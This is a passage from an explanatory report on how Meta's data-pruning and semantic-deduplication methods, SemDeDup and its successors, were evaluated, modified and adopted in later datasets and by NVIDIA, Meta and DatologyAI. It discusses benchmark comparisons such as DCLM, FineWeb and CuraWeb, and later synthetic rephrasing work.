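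They also measured demographic bias, which the SemDeDup paper had not. In photographs of people in 52 roles and occupations, they compared how often each model recognized the role when the person looked masculine and when the person looked feminine. After SemDeDup, the average gap grew from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points, and the gap for the worst role grew from 30.3 to 34.6. Gender skew in image search also rose. The effects on gaps by skin tone, race and age were mixed, with some narrowing.

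Slyman and colleagues' remedy, FairDeDup, relies on the fact that SemDeDup's choice of which duplicate to keep hardly affects accuracy. They write short captions describing 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and embed them. Within each cluster, FairDeDup tracks how well the images kept so far represent each caption. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented caption. With half the data removed, the worst-class gender gap was 29.8 points, slightly below the full-data figure, and standard accuracy was about the same as with SemDeDup.

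FairDeDup widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people to 7.5 points, from 6.3 with the full data and 5.9 with SemDeDup. It also can't rebalance two groups that k-means has already put in separate clusters. Still, the work is clear evidence of SemDeDup's influence, because an outside team reran the method at full scale, found a fault and built a modified version.

### SemDeDup among DCLM's filters

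Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, applied the DataComp design to language models. Their benchmark, DCLM, provides 240 trillion tokens of web text, fixed training recipes for models of about 400 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 test tasks. Its main score, CORE, averages results on 22 of those tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers 100.

The comparison tested seven model-based filters, including SemDeDup, by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. The baseline, which used none of the seven, scored 27.5. SemDeDup scored 27.1, and a fastText classifier scored highest, at 30.2. FastText is a simple and very fast program that classifies a page by its words and word pairs. This classifier was trained to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of good example, answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit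 forum for plain explanations.

SemDeDup showed no gain on those numbers. The gap of 0.4 points could be noise, since Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs. The test was fair if the question is whether SemDeDup can replace a quality classifier. It can't, and its inventors never suggested that it could. SemDeDup doesn't measure quality, so it keeps a page of gibberish as long as no other page resembles it.

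As a test of deduplication, the comparison was much less fair, for two reasons. First, the baseline was a reproduction of RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, that had already been filtered with rules against spam and, as far as the paper's description of its pipeline shows, deduplicated with MinHash. SemDeDup could only remove what was left, and its own paper had reported little advantage on already cleaned text.

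Second, the pool was too small to contain many copies. For models of this size, entrants work with a random 1.64 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens. A page with 100 near-copies in the full collection would have, on average, fewer than one in that sample. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) simulated this effect in *The FineWeb Datasets*, using a collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. Almost every document was unique in a random sample of a billion tokens, but most appeared several times in a sample of a trillion. Small training runs therefore tend to hide the benefit of deduplication, whichever method is used.

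DCLM's table gives results for each filter on its own. A better trial would have run SemDeDup first and the classifier second, at a larger scale, and compared the result with the classifier alone. To build the final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, DCLM removed near-duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen, and then kept the 10% of pages that the fastText classifier scored highest. The Bloom filter performed about as well as MinHash and scaled better to very large collections. DCLM tested SemDeDup but did not use it in the final dataset, even though Abbas, by then at DatologyAI, was one of the paper's authors.

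### FineWeb and the cost of removing too much

FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its builders compared each design choice by training otherwise identical models with 1.71 billion parameters. Their paper cites none of the three Meta papers and tests none of their methods. For deduplication they relied on MinHash, with 112 hashes of each document's five-word sequences in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight hashes agree in any group. If a share s of their sequences overlaps, the chance of a match is

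1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which is 77% at an overlap of 0.75 and almost 99% at 0.85. That is a good deal stricter than D4's baseline, with its 20 hashes, so there would have been fewer leftover templates for a method like D4 to find.

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all the snapshots together, working from newest to oldest and removing from each whatever had appeared in a newer one. This cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, including many pages that recur from one crawl to the next. The model trained on this data was clearly better and performed about as well as one trained on RefinedWeb.

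To find out why, they took a 2013 snapshot of which global deduplication had kept only about 10%. They trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and turn up in later crawls, so global deduplication keeps only one copy of each, while junk found in only one old crawl all survives and makes up a larger share of the dataset.

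The team hypothesizes that deduplication helps mainly by shrinking enormous groups, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing duplicates from groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. If so, this is a problem for SemDeDup, which reduces every group to one member regardless of size and uses a looser definition of a duplicate than MinHash. FineWeb didn't test that case, and the LAION results suggest that for images the harm is small until pruning becomes severe. But for web text, the hypothesis is a good reason not to assume that less redundant data is better.

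Filtering pages by quality brought the bigger improvement. For FineWeb-Edu, the FineWeb team had Meta's Llama 3 70B model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small regression model to predict the ratings from each page's embedding, applied it to all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

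FineWeb-Edu uses embeddings to score each page individually, not to compare pages with one another. The paper traces this approach to the filters used for Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3. One side effect resembles D4's. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic text better than the model trained on FineWeb did, but it predicted ordinary web text worse.

DCLM-Baseline soon overtook FineWeb-Edu. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 280 billion tokens scored 48.9 on CORE with DCLM-Baseline and 41.9 with FineWeb-Edu. Both datasets were built with quality classifiers and conventional deduplication, so the Meta methods had little influence on the leading open text datasets of 2024.

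### A softer threshold in CuraWeb

Semantic deduplication returned in *CuraWeb*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan. Their dataset contains 2 trillion tokens of English web text. They first ran MinHash, which cut 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and then compared embeddings within clusters, which removed another 19%. Much of the text found in this second pass was templated, such as tax and salary calculators that differ only in the place and the numbers. The D4 team had found the same kind of page three years earlier, but *CuraWeb* doesn't cite D4.

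CuraWeb cites SemDeDup as an example of deduplication by embeddings and for the fixed similarity threshold that CuraWeb aims to replace. In specialist fields, where documents share a lot of vocabulary, deduplicating with such a threshold can remove pages with different content. CuraWeb estimates that 37.5% of matches were wrong even at similarities of 0.99 or more, and that 85% were wrong between 0.90 and 0.92.

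CuraWeb gives documents penalty points instead. A match at 0.99 or above adds 8 points, one between 0.98 and 0.99 adds 7, and so on down to 2 points at 0.90. It removes a document only if the total exceeds 10, so a single match is never enough. The share of deletions in the top band that were mistakes fell, but only to 28%. The team also ran an ablation without semantic deduplication, a kind of test missing from DCLM's table. Benchmark scores fell, which suggests that semantic deduplication can help even after other cleaning.

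Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on CuraWeb for 200 billion tokens with a fixed recipe, averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. CuraWeb also beat two newer datasets, Nemotron-CC (45.7%) and Dolma 3 (45.3%), and kept its lead over DCLM-Baseline when training continued to a trillion tokens. How much of the lead comes from deduplication is unclear, because CuraWeb also changed the quality filters and document sampling.

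The sampling step may also draw on the Meta work, but this link is less certain. It gives each document a diversity score equal to the distance within its cluster times the distance between clusters, the same product DBP uses for complexity. Li and colleagues don't cite DBP. They say they built their sampler on *SampleMix*, by Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025), a method for balancing quality and diversity that several of the same researchers had worked on. The formula may have come from DBP through an intermediate paper, or the Meituan researchers may have arrived at it themselves, since multiplying the two distances is a natural thing to try.

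## Use in production systems and in the later work of Morcos's collaborators

Companies that train models for customers usually disclose less about their data than the DCLM and FineWeb papers do. A few name their methods, including NVIDIA and Meta, which have both described steps that draw on SemDeDup.

### SemDeDup at NVIDIA and Meta

NVIDIA's Cosmos models, made for developers of robots and self-driving cars, generate video that predicts how a scene will unfold. To train them, the company cut about 20 million hours of video into short clips, filtered out unsuitable ones and captioned the rest. It then removed semantic duplicates, using an approach that *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) attributes to SemDeDup and DataComp. NVIDIA grouped the clips into 10,000 clusters for this step and removed about 30% of the training data.

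NVIDIA changed one rule by keeping the clip with the highest resolution from each group of duplicates, instead of the least typical one. The choice of which duplicate to keep hardly affects accuracy, and NVIDIA, like FairDeDup, used it for a purpose of its own. NVIDIA's description of the step doesn't compare Cosmos with a model trained on all the clips, so it shows that NVIDIA adopted deduplication but not whether this made Cosmos better.

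The company also offers the method to others through NeMo Curator, a software library for preparing training data that includes a semantic deduplication module. NVIDIA's manual page for the module, *Semantic Deduplication*, cites SemDeDup as its basis and lists the same steps. By default, the software makes 100 clusters and treats two documents as duplicates only if their similarity is at least 0.99. The manual advises against embedding text with general language models such as OPT, which Abbas and colleagues had used, and recommends models trained to embed sentences. It gives no measurements of the effect on trained models. The ready-made module makes SemDeDup much easier to try, but its availability doesn't show how many teams have used it.

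Meta used semantic deduplication at a later stage, in the post-training of its Llama 3 language models. Post-training teaches a model to respond to requests, using example conversations that in this case were mostly written by other models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites SemDeDup and a paper by Liu and colleagues for the following procedure:

1. Embed each complete conversation with RoBERTa, an older language model, and cluster the embeddings.
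2. Within each cluster, rank the conversations by quality score times difficulty score.
3. Go down the ranking and keep a conversation only if its similarity to everything already kept in that cluster is below a threshold.

When two conversations were nearly the same, Meta kept the better and harder one, whereas SemDeDup does not factor in quality. Meta used this deduplication step alongside quality and difficulty filters and did not report separate results for it.

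The influence on Llama 3's image data is more doubtful. Meta embedded the images with SSCD, a model built to detect copied pictures, and clustered the embeddings with k-means. It then linked images whose similarity exceeded a threshold and kept one from each linked group. These steps are close to SemDeDup's, but the Llama 3 paper cites SemDeDup only as evidence that deduplication saves compute, and it credits SSCD for the detection. The Llama team may have borrowed the procedure or arrived at it separately.

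Meta had also employed SemDeDup's inventors, so Llama 3 says less about the method's reach than Cosmos does.

### Text pipelines since 2025

*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing text, documents the use of SemDeDup outside the large companies. The model's developers selected manufacturing pages from FineWeb, which still contained many repeated pages because the FineWeb team had deduplicated each crawl separately. They ran MinHash first, as *SemDeDup* recommends, and then their own implementation of SemDeDup.

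MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of the documents. That figure doesn't separate out SemDeDup's contribution, but the MinHash settings left many near-duplicates for it to remove. With 20 groups of 20 hashes, two documents with an overlap of 0.75 have a 1 − (1 − 0.75^20)^20 chance of matching, or about 6%, compared with 77% under FineWeb's settings.

Other recent teams have relied on wording instead of embeddings to find duplicates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies, finds likely near-copies with MinHash and then checks each pair by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Its designers prioritized speed so they could rerun it whenever new data arrived. Because the pipeline compares wording, it would keep both of two pages that express the same content in different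 words.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a collection of European Portuguese text, cites SemDeDup as one option but calls MinHash "the standard approach at scale". *PUFFER* (2026), a paper on deduplicating collections that keep growing, lists D4 among its references. Neither citation is evidence that the method was used.

NVIDIA, Meta and the ManufactuBERT team describe using Morcos's data pruning work to remove near-copies. None of them describes taking SSL Prototypes' further step of dropping typical examples that have no near-copy.

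### Abbas, Tirumala and Leavitt

Methods can also spread without citation when people change jobs. Morcos's personal website lists people he mentored, including Sorscher, Geirhos, Abbas and Tirumala, who between them were first authors of the three Meta papers. Ganguli co-mentored Sorscher. The website also lists Matthew Leavitt, who worked with Morcos at FAIR in 2019 and 2020, before the pruning papers.

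Amro Abbas is the most direct link between the Meta papers and DatologyAI. He was an AI resident at FAIR in 2022 and 2023, led SemDeDup and then DBP, and had joined DatologyAI by the time he co-wrote DCLM in 2024. He is also credited as a contributor to the company's synthetic data research and its work on Arcee's Trinity models.

Kushal Tirumala was a visiting researcher at FAIR from 2021 to 2023. He worked on SemDeDup, D4 and DBP, the three Meta methods that followed SSL Prototypes. Unlike Abbas, he is not credited in DatologyAI's synthetic data paper.

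Leavitt wrote none of the three Meta papers, though his name appears in the D4 paper's acknowledgments. At FAIR he led *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, a study of the inner workings of networks rather than of data selection. According to James Le's interview notes, it investigated how class selectivity, a unit's tendency to respond more strongly to one class of image than to others, affects what a network can do.

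He then became head of data research at MosaicML, a company that helped others train models and that Databricks later bought. *Perplexed by Perplexity*, a 2024 paper he wrote with researchers at Databricks, prunes a larger model's training data based on the perplexity a small language model assigns to each document. Unlike D4, this method scores each document separately and does not compare documents with one another.

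According to AI Engineer, Morcos, Leavitt and the engineer Bogdan Gaza founded DatologyAI in September 2023. Amplify Partners, one of the company's investors, writes in *Our Investment in Datology* that Morcos recruited Leavitt as a co-founder. Leavitt had worked on data research at MosaicML, so the company's methods probably came from more than one source.

### What DatologyAI kept and added

Morcos (2026), in *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, a conference talk, divided the company's process into four stages:

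1. **Clean:** remove malformed or extremely short documents, and remove text that overlaps with the benchmarks later used to test the model.
2. **Curate:** score quality, balance topics, reduce semantic redundancy and match the data to the tasks the model is meant to do.
3. **Create:** rephrase the selected documents in many formats to produce more training text.
4. **Compose:** decide how much of each source to use and in what order, usually over at least three phases of training.

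The second stage most clearly draws on the Meta papers. Morcos described removing examples that convey very similar information "even if they're not the same pixels", which is close to SemDeDup's definition of a semantic duplicate, though he did not name an algorithm. In Imbue's 2024 interview *Ari Morcos, DatologyAI*, he said that some redundancy is necessary and that different concepts need different amounts of it. DBP applies the same principle by keeping more examples from varied clusters than from tight ones.

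Matching data to tasks departs further from SSL Prototypes, which ranks images without considering what the model is for. Morcos now says that no dataset is best for every purpose. A legal model, for example, needs more legal text than a medical one. He reported that in work for Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal information, training a model on a further 100 billion tokens raised its score on a legal benchmark by about five points. Most of those tokens were general text, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

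Morcos calls data quality a compute multiplier, meaning that a model trained on better data reaches the same performance with less computation. He describes the goal as getting the most information from each new example, the quantity tracked by the theory in the 2022 paper. He also calls that paper the "proof of principle" for DatologyAI and says it showed that well-chosen data can change a scaling law's exponent. The theory supports this only while the pruning metric is accurate enough and the fraction of data kept continues to shrink.

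### Rephrasing selected text

The third stage goes furthest beyond the Meta papers, which only selected from existing data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents DatologyAI's method for rewriting web pages with a language model, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive style. Pratyush Maini, who had led T-MARS, and Vineeth Dorna did the core research. Maini and colleagues had introduced this kind of rephrasing in 2024 with their WRAP method.

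The main experiments compared training sets in which 40% of the tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The 8-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model, trained on 180 billion tokens, averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, 7.1 points above a model trained only on RedPajama and 2.6 points above one that used Nemotron-Synth, NVIDIA's rephrased data. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times less training. That ratio doesn't include the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

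Selection still matters because the company has to choose which pages to rewrite. BeyondWeb started from a high-quality subset of DCLM, whereas the WRAP baseline rewrote RedPajama pages. At 3 billion parameters, the BeyondWeb model scored 60.8% and the WRAP model scored 55.3%. Part of that gap may come from the better source pages. The researchers tested source quality separately and found that rewriting better pages helped, but that good sources alone were not enough.

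They also found that a fairly small model can do the rewriting. In a smaller test, models trained with text from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.2% for an 8-billion-parameter rewriter and 45.5% with no rewritten text. Variety of format mattered more in long training runs. Rewriting everything as questions and answers gave early gains that levelled off, while BeyondWeb's mixture of formats kept helping.

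D4 showed that a second pass over well-chosen text can help a model more than new text chosen at random. Rephrasing also reuses good documents, but presents the same information in a different form on each pass. In his 2026 talk, Morcos still recommended repeating good data over adding poor data, up to a limit he did not specify.

### Results for whole pipelines

Morcos also reported results for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. DatologyAI replaced MAmmoTH-VL, a dataset of about 25 billion tokens, with a curated version and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points. This is good evidence for the company's curation as a whole, but Morcos did not say how much of the gain came from any one step, such as removing redundancy.

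His other comparison has a more striking number but is weaker evidence. The curated model came within about one point of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with 145 times less training compute, but the two models' different developers also made different choices about much more than data. The 25 billion tokens were also used to train an adapter that connects a text model to a vision model, and Morcos did not say whether the 145-fold figure includes the compute used to train the text and vision models themselves.

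DatologyAI's largest documented project is Trinity Large, a language model from the American company Arcee AI. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that DatologyAI curated all the pretraining data. DatologyAI assembled a mix of 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion of them. The share of mathematics and code rose in the later phases of training.

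DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages with methods that extend BeyondWeb. If all of this text went into the 20-trillion-token training mix, at least 40% of the mix was synthetic. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the rephrasing in some detail but name no method for selecting or deduplicating documents, and they evaluate the curation only as a whole, by the finished models' benchmark scores. Trinity Large is therefore evidence that a customer trusted DatologyAI with a very large training run, but the contribution of SemDeDup or any other method developed at Meta can't be determined from it.

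### What companies keep secret

Morcos said in the same talk that companies publish very little about data curation because its importance to building models gives them a strong reason not to share their methods. The conference's written summary attributes this to commercial incentives. DatologyAI has the same incentive, since it sells data curation.

This secrecy makes influence hard to measure. A team may use SemDeDup without mentioning it in its model report, so the published cases give only a minimum for adoption. They are probably also unrepresentative. Meta and Arcee release their models for others to download, and NVIDIA sells the chips that NeMo Curator runs on, so all three have reasons to explain their work that a company with a closed model lacks.

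Secrecy is not evidence of hidden use either. Morcos's description of the 2022 paper as DatologyAI's foundation is a first-hand account, but he has a commercial interest in that history. Abbas, SemDeDup's lead inventor, has worked at the company since at least 2024. DatologyAI could still be using SemDeDup, a descendant of DBP, or something unrelated to either, and the published descriptions of Trinity's data are consistent with all three.
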